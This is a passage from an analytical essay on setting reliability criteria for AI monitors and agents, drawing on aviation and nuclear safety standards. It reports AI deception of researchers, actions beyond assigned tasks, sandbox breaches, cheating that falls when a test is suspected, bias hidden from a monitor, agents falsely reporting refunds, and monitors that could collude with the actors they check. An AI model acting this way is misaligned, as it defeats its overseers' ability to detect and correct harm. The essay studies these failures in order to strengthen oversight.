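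The limit also covers dangerous actions that the monitor never checks. If the monitor is offline for 1% of the actor's actions and the actor keeps working, about 10 dangerous actions per million go unchecked. That reaches the limit even if the monitor catches every other dangerous action. The actor therefore has to stop whenever a monitor that safety depends on breaks down, but it can keep working without one that is only an extra safeguard.

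### Simple checkers and complex doers

In the Doer/Checker design for self-driving vehicles, the Checker can meet the stricter standard because its job is easier. The Doer has to find a good path through traffic, while the Checker only has to reject unsafe paths, and it can use crude rules if they are conservative. In an example from *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, the Checker keeps a wide margin around every obstacle, so it may keep the vehicle out of an alley only slightly wider than the vehicle.

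Designers who want the vehicle to use the alley may let the Doer overrule the Checker. A malfunctioning Doer can then overrule it too, so the Doer must meet the same high standard as the Checker, and the design loses its main advantage. Koopman and colleagues argue that designers must accept either a restrictive Checker or a more complex one that takes more work to assure. Anthropic chose a complex one for Claude Code, since only a language model can work out what a user meant by "clean up old branches".

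DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, sorts software into levels and lists the verification objectives each level must meet. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* matches three of the levels to failure rates.

| DO-178B level | Failure rate per hour | Verification objectives |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 66 |

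The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a fleet's lifetime flying hours. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, then a rate of one in a billion per hour for each type of failure would lead to about one catastrophe in the fleet's lifetime.

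According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a Level C component with a Level A monitor can form a Level A system. At these levels, the monitor's standard is 10,000 times as strict as the component's.

The levels measure how much work went into checking the software, and nobody has confirmed the failure rates by testing. Rushby calculates that a test of the Level A rate would take 114,000 years. Level A requires just one more objective than Level B, although its failure rate is supposed to be a hundred times lower. Software has caused several incidents but no crashes, so he thinks the true failure rate for flight software may be nearer one in 10 million.

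Claude Code and Codex both fail Koopman's test, which assumes that the Doer (here, the agent) is malicious and knows every detail of the design. Claude Code doesn't check edits inside the project, and in OpenAI's snapshot only 720 of 10,000 Codex actions went to the monitor. A malicious agent could therefore do some harm through actions the monitor never checks, so the agent needs its own acceptance criterion.

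Koopman and colleagues would want strong evidence for any claim by a developer that coding agents don't mean harm. An agent can also do harm by accident while unmonitored, as the unchecked file edits in Ji and colleagues' tests show.

The Doer's own reports are a poor substitute for a Checker. Some vehicle designs rely on a heartbeat, a regular signal to the safety system that the driving software is still running. But a timer can keep sending the signal after much of the software has crashed or started producing wrong results. Similarly, the customer-service agents in Advani's study told customers about refunds they had never issued.

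### The advantage of a possibly perfect monitor

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that an engineer might reasonably hope to show that its design has no faults.

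Littlewood and Rushby call a component *perfect* if it would never have a critical failure, however long it ran. An engineer can't be certain a component is perfect but can estimate the probability that it isn't. Let p be that probability for a monitor, and F the failure rate of the component it monitors.

Harm occurs only if the component fails and the monitor misses the failure. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so harm is possible only if the monitor is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so a flaw is no more likely to exist at the moments when the other component fails. The rate of harm is therefore at most

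**F × p**

If an actor errs once in 1,000 actions and there is a 1% chance that its monitor has any relevant flaw, the expected rate of harm is at most one in 100,000, even if a flawed monitor misses every dangerous action.

This pessimistic assumption makes the formula simple, because the bound on a possibly perfect monitor has no covariance term. With two ordinary, fallible components, an engineer has to add the covariance of their failures, which is usually unknown.

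The bound needs a term for failures caused by anything the two components share, such as a fuel gauge that both read. If M is the rate of undetected failures from shared parts, the bound becomes M + F × p. Littlewood and Rushby expect M to be much smaller than F in a well-designed aircraft system. When the monitor is a copy of the actor, M also includes undetected failures caused by any misconception they share. M could then be nearly as large as F, and the bound would guarantee almost no protection.

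### False alarms when danger is rare

As with AI monitors, a reactor's protection system misses fewer emergencies when emergencies are rarer, but it doesn't raise fewer false alarms. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula for total risk, the rate of emergencies therefore multiplies the term for missed emergencies but not the term for false alarms.

A monitor may therefore need a stronger guarantee against false alarms than against misses. In one example, a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection is low enough to greatly reduce the risk from misses, but the requirement is one in a million if a false alarm could do serious damage. That requirement can be relaxed if a false alarm does little harm by design, or after realistic tests, but only if they produce no false alarms.

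A false alarm from a monitor can be dangerous, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor that checked whether the aircraft's data were physically plausible treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor's false alarm reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery.

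Littlewood and Rushby note that this monitor worked exactly as specified. Its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have helped.

Users also can't escape frequent false alarms as easily when safety depends on the monitor. If they switch it off, they have to stop the actor too or run it at a level of risk the company has already rejected. If the monitor were only an extra safeguard, they could switch it off when it became too disruptive and accept somewhat more risk.

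### The A340 fuel emergency

An attempt to avoid false alarms probably contributed to an Airbus A340's fuel emergency in February 2005. The aircraft was over Europe, flying from Hong Kong to London, when two of its four engines stopped. Their tanks were empty and the other two engines' tanks were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

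Littlewood and Rushby explain what went wrong. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks. The computers compared their condition, and the healthier one sent the commands. Both had known faults that day, and the one judged healthier could not send anything over the data connection. It computed the right commands, but the pumps never received them.

A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. This rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensor data and could judge the levels better than the simpler device. On this flight, the rule suppressed a warning the crew needed. The official investigation recommended letting the device trigger a warning at any time.

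The design had the weakness that Koopman and colleagues describe, because the condition of the component being monitored determined whether the monitor's alarm took effect. Testing the fuel-level device alone would not have revealed this. A company that relies on a monitor therefore has to test everything between a dangerous action and the point where somebody or something stops it. For an AI monitor that only reports to people, this includes whether they read the report in time.

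Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the A340 should have monitored how evenly fuel was distributed among its tanks. This check would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight, and they think it would seldom have raised a false one.

### Whether a language model could be near perfect

Anthropic's monitor missed about nine of its 52 test actions, and a single miss shows that a monitor is imperfect. Its probability of imperfection, p, is therefore 1, so the bound F × p equals F, the same as with no monitor. The monitor still prevents harm, but a developer can't use this bound to show how much and has to measure the miss rate on the actor's own dangerous actions instead.

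A language model that had passed every test would still lack the main evidence for perfection that Littlewood and Rushby want, which is a formal specification of the critical properties and a proof that the software satisfies it. There is no formal specification of what a user has authorized, and wrong conclusions about authorization caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, testing alone can show that a component fails less than about once in 10,000 demands, but only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real use and the testers can reliably tell a failure from a success. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is that low, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 dangerous actions without a miss. Showing that the rate is below 1% would need about 300 such actions. A language model might well meet the 1%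 limit for accidents, which a developer can collect from ordinary work.

Deliberate harm is harder to test for, because an actor trying to avoid detection might behave differently in tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

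A simple program can come much closer to perfection on a narrow task. The 20-line program in Xu's experiment beat all nine language models at catching obvious leaks of customer data. A developer could also write a program that rejects every command to delete a branch on the shared server, then prove that it does so. Tools for *runtime verification* can generate a monitor from a formally stated rule.

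Such a program would also block deletions that the user had asked for, just as the cautious Checker keeps the vehicle out of the alley. But a developer could use simple rules to prevent the few actions that would be disastrous, and add a language model to judge the rest. The language model would then only need to be better than having no monitor for those actions.

### What AI developers rely on

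AI companies also have to decide how far to rely on monitors to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from *misalignment*, in which a model has goals its developers did not intend. The report argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards, including monitoring, would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

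If the arguments about ability and alignment are right, Anthropic's monitors are an extra protection. If both are wrong, safety depends on the monitors and other safeguards, and Anthropic is less confident in those. It considers safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

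METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

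The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, an imperfect monitor was acceptable at the time because the models probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe even without one. That reason weakens as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security implications, Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

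A search from the same summer shows how relying on an automated check can go wrong. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems because an outside partner had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts for affected sessions, and disclosed three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

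Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the search has high recall. A search that missed 40% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools. Its interpretability team considers them reliable enough to supplement other safeguards, but not to serve as a primary line of defense.

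The team wants better tools of this kind because monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that depends on written reasoning could therefore lose recall when a company upgrades the actor, even if the monitor stays the same. Claude Code's command monitor should be affected less because it is never given the agent's reasoning.

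### Whether the monitor must be aligned

One can also apply Koopman's test to the monitor by supposing that it is trying to cause harm. If it can only allow or block actions, it can't delete anything itself, but it could approve every dangerous action. If the monitor was an added safeguard, the user would then be about as badly off as without it, or worse off if they had become less careful. The monitor could also block harmless actions at damaging moments, such as halfway through a password change.

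A monitor that safety depends on could do much more damage this way. If the actor attempts 1,000 dangerous actions per million and the monitor approves them all, harm rises to 100 times the tolerated rate. Testing would catch a failure this obvious, but it might miss a selective one. Suppose the monitor blocks 990 of the 1,000 and deliberately approves the ten most destructive. It has 99% recall and meets the 1% limit, but it may have let through most of the harm.

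Using a copy of the actor as the monitor makes this more likely. If the actor takes a dangerous action because of a goal its developers did not intend, the copy may have the same goal and therefore approve the action. The monitor would then tend to fail when the company needs it.

A monitor needs to report danger honestly and not favor the actor's goals over its instructions, but it doesn't need to have good values in general. A simple program has no goals of its own that would lead it to misreport danger or side with the actor. A language model has to meet a broader requirement as its role grows. A monitor that sends the actor reasons for a block, as OpenAI's Auto-review does, could use them to influence what the actor does next. A monitor that can run commands to investigate a request is also an actor and has to meet an actor's criterion.

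No settled methods exist for detecting such goals, so a company can't yet show that a language model meets this requirement to anything like an aviation standard. But it can make safety depend less on the monitor, for example by removing the agent's access to live databases and keeping backups that the agent can't reach. If this cuts the actions that could do lasting harm from 1,000 per million to 10, the company can again use a monitor that misses half of those actions.

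## Setting and testing the criteria for each role

A company that removes its agent's access to live databases still has to show how much this reduces the danger, and whether the monitor catches enough of what remains. The table lists criteria that a developer can test, based on the arguments so far. As before, T is the rate of harmful actions the company tolerates, and a is the rate at which the monitored actor attempts them.

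| | Actor | Added monitor | Relied-upon monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Harmful actions per action taken | Harm prevented, minus the cost of false alarms and of running it | Miss rate, with the worst harms counted separately |
| Cases | Ordinary tasks, in the proportions expected in use | This actor's own dangerous and harmless actions | The same, plus any actions that never reach the monitor |
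| Threshold | Harm rate at most T | Benefit above zero, at the alarm setting users will get | Miss rate at most T/a, at the alarm setting users will get |
| Comparator | Not running the actor | Whatever safeguard would otherwise be there, if any | Not running the actor |
| Evidence | About 3/T trials without harm | Often a few dozen dangerous actions and a few thousand harmless ones | About 3a/T dangerous actions without a miss |
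| If it fails | Cut the actor's access, or run it only under a relied-upon monitor | Adjust or remove the monitor; the actor keeps running | Stop the actor |

### Why an actor needs many ordinary trials

Suppose a company tolerates one harmful action in 10,000. If an actor's true rate of harm is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass without harm is (1−p)ⁿ. The developer wants enough trials that an actor right at the limit would get through by luck only 5% of the time. Setting (1−p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for n gives

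**n ≈ 3/p**

This is the *rule of three*. For a limit of one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials with no harm. If one trial ends in harm, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 trials, and if two do, about 63,000.

Actors that meet the limit can often fail this test. An actor whose true rate of harm is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without harm, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. A developer who wants a reasonably safe actor to pass should plan for more trials and allow a few failures.

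The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 actions come from 300 long sessions, and an agent that misreads a request early on carries the mistake through the rest of the session. Each session then counts as one trial, and 300 sessions without harm show only that fewer than 1% of sessions cause harm.

A count of zero also depends on how well the developer looks for harm. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. If a checker notices only half of all harmful actions, a developer needs twice as many clean trials to reach the same bound. When UK AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, it estimated how often the monitor missed cheating that people had found, and treated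 the counts as lower bounds.

A developer can avoid most of these trials by testing only situations that offer a dangerous option. If one ordinary action in 100 offers such an option, 30,000 ordinary actions include about 300 such situations, and the other 29,700 actions provide very little evidence. Running 300 of these situations without harm therefore supports nearly the same claim as running all 30,000 actions without harm. But the developer has to know how often these situations arise in real work, and the test situations have to resemble the real ones.

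### Why a monitor needs labeled failures

A monitor's recall is measured only on dangerous actions, and ordinary work contains few of them. At a base rate of 100 dangerous actions per million, the 30,000 trials that test an actor would produce about three. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 300, even if the monitor missed none, and collecting that many would take about three million actions. Somebody also has to identify the 300 as dangerous without relying on the monitor. Anthropic explains that its set of real overeager actions is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody then has to capture and label it.

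About nine misses in those 52 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the monitor's miss rate. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because harmless actions are plentiful. About 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions give an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%. Estimating the miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 labeled dangerous actions.

For an added monitor, 52 cases can be enough. In the earlier example with 100 dangerous actions per million, the monitor is worth adding if it catches more than about 4% of dangerous actions, and even at the low end of the interval it catches 70%. The same 52 cases don't settle whether a relied-upon monitor misses at most 20%, because the measured miss rate is 17% but the true rate could be 30%.

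### What monitor tests get wrong

Real failures are scarce, so developers create synthetic ones for testing. GovAI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Claude Code's monitor missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, about a third of its miss rate on real overeager actions. Leaks may be easier to catch, but a developer with only the synthetic set would have expected the monitor to miss far fewer than it did on the real actions.

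Real cases can also be a biased test of a monitor, because they include only the misbehavior that someone noticed. OpenAI says its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

A developer usually sets the decision threshold on one collection of harmless actions and then uses it on others, where the false-alarm rate may be different. Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% of cases, but on new cases from the same benchmark, two monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0%. For the 18.7% result, Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases probably differed in some way from those used to set the threshold. At a stricter setting, the monitors caught only a few attacks, all in tasks involving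 Slack, the workplace chat program. A single recall figure would not have shown how uneven the protection was.

Setting a threshold also requires a minimum number of harmless cases, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Gao's method needs 59 independent harmless cases to support a 5% limit on false alarms and 29 to support a 10% limit. Another benchmark had only 23, so the method set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which someone reading only the results would have seen as a false-alarm rate of zero.

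**The labels may be wrong.** Testers can usually check whether a command deleted a database. A monitor for misaligned agents may also have to judge whether a model was trying to deceive somebody, which is much harder to check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

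In one example, a model was trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. The summaries look the same either way, so a researcher can't tell from them whether a deception monitor should raise an alarm.

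When a prompt asks a model to deceive, it can also be unclear whether the model is really deceiving. The model may be playing a character, or the prompt may have changed what it believes, making its false statement an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as looking only for statements the model believes to be false, or taking labels from its written reasoning. They expect these to help but not to be enough.

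Even a modest share of wrong labels makes a strict criterion impossible to test. If 10% of the cases labeled deceptive are really honest, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 10% of them. A monitor could then show a miss rate below 1% only if it had learned to repeat the labelers' mistakes.

**The test may cover only the first filter.** Anthropic reports how often its offline monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. The effect can be large, as when the second pass in Claude Code raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. GovAI recommends that companies

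- report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- report the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer;
- report the share of those that the reviewer escalates;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

The share of attacks a company acts on is the product of the three shares. If the company monitors 95% of outputs, 80% of attacks in those outputs reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of the attacks they receive, the company acts on about 68% of attacks. Publishing only the 80% would make its monitoring look better than it is. A monitor that the company relies on has to meet its limit using the 68% figure.

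### How developers judged actors in 2026

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal tests, it reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Unauthorized actions are more serious when an actor works this way, because there may be nobody watching when it takes them.

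These findings would not settle whether GPT-6.1 Astra could work as a monitor. A model can't exceed its assigned tasks if its only output is a verdict. Deceiving researchers is more worrying in that role, because a monitor's verdicts are useful only if they are honest. OpenAI would need to measure how often the deception affects verdicts, and on which actions.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November after testing it in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means little, because telling those rates apart reliably would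 take around 120,000 scenarios per model.

A rate of 3.1% would be alarming in ordinary work, but these scenarios gave the model an opportunity to commit a violation, which most tasks don't. If one ordinary task in 1,000 offered a similar opportunity, the same behavior would cause about 31 violations per million tasks. The test is therefore good for comparing models but can't by itself show that one of them meets a limit such as T.

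Developers still decide partly by judgment. In the system card for its previous model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) attributed its higher rating of alignment risk to increased uncertainty after the security incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each new model and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. But on biological threats, he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have led to the opposite decision. Developers could specify that result in advance by writing down the criterion before the test.

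### When the actor suspects a test

Low rates of harm are weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and inconsistent tool responses or data can reveal a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, which provides evidence from outside staged tests.

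Mythos 5.2 voiced the suspicion that it might be in an evaluation more often than other recent Claude models did. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without acting differently, so Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion influenced a choice. A judge model found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed behavior, or in which direction.

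Without an estimate of how often suspicion was present, the low rate of sandbox violations, 3.1% of scenarios, is compatible with very different behavior in real use. Suppose suspicion prevented every violation where it was present. If it was present in 43% of scenarios, all the violations came from the other 57%, and the rate without suspicion would be about 5%. If it was present in 96%, that rate would be about 78%. Neither result is a forecast, because the 43% and 96% figures come from other tests and the assumption is extreme.

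A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on a different task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't built as a trap. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one explicit statement in one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

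A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its behavior worse. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A developer who discarded such cases would be assuming that the model can tell a simulation from reality, which it could not do in July.

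### Whether suspicion distorts monitor tests

A monitor is easier than an actor to test without revealing the test, because it usually doesn't need a simulated environment. An actor's simulated files, websites and users have to be convincing over many steps, and any inconsistency can reveal the test. A command monitor reads a record and gives a verdict. If the developer replays a real record with the prompt used in deployment, the monitor receives exactly the input it would have received in deployment, with no signs of a test.

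Synthetic attacks lack that protection. A monitor that recognizes a transcript as invented might treat the test as likely to contain something dangerous and block more than usual, making its measured recall too high. It might also treat the action as having no real consequences and approve it when it would otherwise have blocked it, which would make measured recall too low. The studies of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 measured the models' behavior as actors, so they don't establish the size or direction of any effect on monitor verdicts.

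The error rates Anthropic published in March for Claude Code's monitor came from Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, so the monitor's verdicts may well have improved, but the March figures can't show that. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. If a new test used only synthetic cases, the effects of the model suspecting a test could look like better judgment.

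A developer could check whether suspecting a test changes the monitor's results by giving it the same actions twice, once with its normal prompt and once with an added line saying that this is a test. If recall and false alarms stay the same, suspicion probably has little influence. If recall rises, the developer should distrust results from cases that look staged. The developer could also mix synthetic attacks with real records of similar length and style, then ask the monitor to pick out the synthetic ones to see how easily it can tell them apart.

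The actor's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect the monitor's test. An actor that behaves well whenever it detects a test gives the monitor fewer dangerous actions to judge, and those may differ from the ones it would take in real work. If the actor writes that its targets are simulated, a monitor that reads this reasoning may accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A test on transcripts without them would then overstate the monitor's recall.

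### One model scored for three roles

Suppose a company is considering a new model, Model X, for two jobs. One is maintaining test projects, where the company tolerates 100 harmful actions per million. The other is working on a customer database, where it tolerates 5. An older agent already maintains the test projects and attempts 50 harmful actions per million, so it doesn't need a monitor there. The company would also like to use the older agent on the database, where it would need a monitor.

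The company first runs Model X as an actor on 30,000 ordinary actions. It then tests Model X as a monitor on 60 dangerous and 5,000 harmless actions taken by the older agent and labeled by people. All the numbers are invented, and the older agent is assumed to make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate in both jobs.

| Role for Model X | Result | Criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor on test projects | 12 harmful actions in 30,000, or 400 per million | At most 100 per million | Fails |
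| Added monitor on test projects | 10 misses in 60; 20 false alarms in 5,000 | Prevents more harm than it costs | Passes |
| Relied-upon monitor on the database | The same misses and false alarms | Misses at most 5/50, or 10% | Fails |

As an actor, Model X took 12 harmful actions in 30,000, which is four times the tolerated rate. An actor exactly at the limit would average three, so the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance.

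Model X is clearly worth adding as a monitor. At 10,000 dollars per dangerous action and 10 dollars per false alarm, the older agent's mistakes on the test projects cost 500,000 dollars per million actions without a monitor. With Model X, the total falls to about 123,000 dollars. Even if the miss rate and false-alarm rate are at the upper ends of their 95% intervals, 28% and 0.6%, Model X saves about 300,000 dollars per million actions.

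On the database, a 17% miss rate lets through about eight dangerous actions per million, but the company tolerates only five. The company could restrict the older agent's access until it attempts only 25 dangerous actions per million, which raises the permitted miss rate to 20%. Model X would then appear to pass, but 60 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of 28%. If its true rate is 17%, the company would need nearly 400 labeled dangerous actions to show that the rate is below 20%, and the restricted agent would take about 16 million actions to produce them.

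## Giving a model a larger role without testing it again

Suppose the company installs Model X as an added monitor on the test projects, where it passed. After six months without a serious incident, a manager gives the older agent access to the customer database because Model X is already watching it. Nobody runs a new test, although the old results show that Model X misses too much to monitor an agent with that access.

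This is a *promotion*, a change that gives a model's output more effect than it had during testing. The older agent's commands can now damage customer data, and whether they do depends on Model X's approval. Promotions take several forms, and each invalidates a different assumption behind the old test.

| Change | What the old test assumed | What to test now |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's advice becomes binding | People can ignore a bad comment | False alarms, at the cost of a block |
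| The company removes the person behind the monitor | Somebody corrects some of the monitor's errors | The errors that get through without that person |
| The monitor's score becomes a training reward | Nobody selects outputs for their scores | Recall on the trained actor's own outputs |
| The monitor receives tools and acts | Its only output is a verdict | Harmful actions, as for any actor |
| The actor gets more freedom because the monitor exists | The actor is acceptable without the monitor | Miss rate against T/a in the new job |

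OpenAI's code reviewer gives advice that authors are free to ignore, and they changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. If every comment blocked the merge, up to 47 in 100 would hold up code that the author would have left alone. The reviewer's false-alarm rate would be the same, but each false alarm would now delay a merge.

Removing a human reviewer can put a monitor over its limit for missed dangerous actions. Suppose someone reads everything Model X approves on the customer database and catches half of the dangerous actions it missed. About four per million then get through, which is within the company's limit of five, but without the reviewer about eight would.

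A monitor that receives tools can do harm itself. As an actor, Model X took 400 harmful actions per million. If it ran one command to investigate each of a million proposed actions, and did harm at the same rate, it would take 400 harmful actions while checking an agent that attempts only 50 in that million. Commands that only read files should be much safer, but a test of Model X's verdicts provides no evidence of whether they are.

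A promotion can be perfectly reasonable if the tests come first, as they did when Anthropic made auto mode the default.

### Why promotions go unnoticed

A model given a larger role usually keeps its name, its weights and its entry on the company's list of approved systems. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 article for company boards, argues that a system can keep its approval and documentation while its practical role changes. A tool introduced to support decisions can end up making them, because people defer to it and the human sign-off becomes a formality. A model approved for summarizing documents may later be used to rank or screen them.

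Erpenbach also includes routine updates by the provider. These change the model rather than its role, so they aren't promotions in the sense used here, but they can make old test results just as unreliable. One such update moved Claude Code's monitor from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

Erpenbach proposes *functional continuity review*, a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision, carries the same risk and is subject to the same duty as the one the board approved. Under this proposal, new integrations, new providers and material model updates could reopen the approval. The article gives generic examples but no data, and it doesn't specify how large a change must be before the approval lapses.

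A company could make the check more definite for a monitor by writing the monitor's role into the approval. The approval would name the actor, the actions the monitor receives, the decision threshold, who reads each verdict and what happens after it. If any of these changed, someone would have to decide whether the old test still applies.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers can use a monitor's scores to train an actor. The actor produces several outputs, the monitor scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The actor learns whatever earns a high score, including any bad behavior that the monitor wrongly approves.

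The simplest version involves no training. In *best-of-n* sampling, a system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. The scorer judges 99.9% of randomly picked outputs correctly, but a system that keeps the best of 1,000 will choose a bad one 63% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs the way people would. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, optimized outputs for high proxy scores, and looked at the gold scores of the results. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n,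 it followed

**R = d·(α − β·d)**

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original model's typical outputs. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the d inside the brackets becomes log d. Proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores and were harder to over-optimize.

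Part of the problem is ordinary statistics. Suppose a score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. An output that scores s points above average is then better, on average, by only

**s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))**

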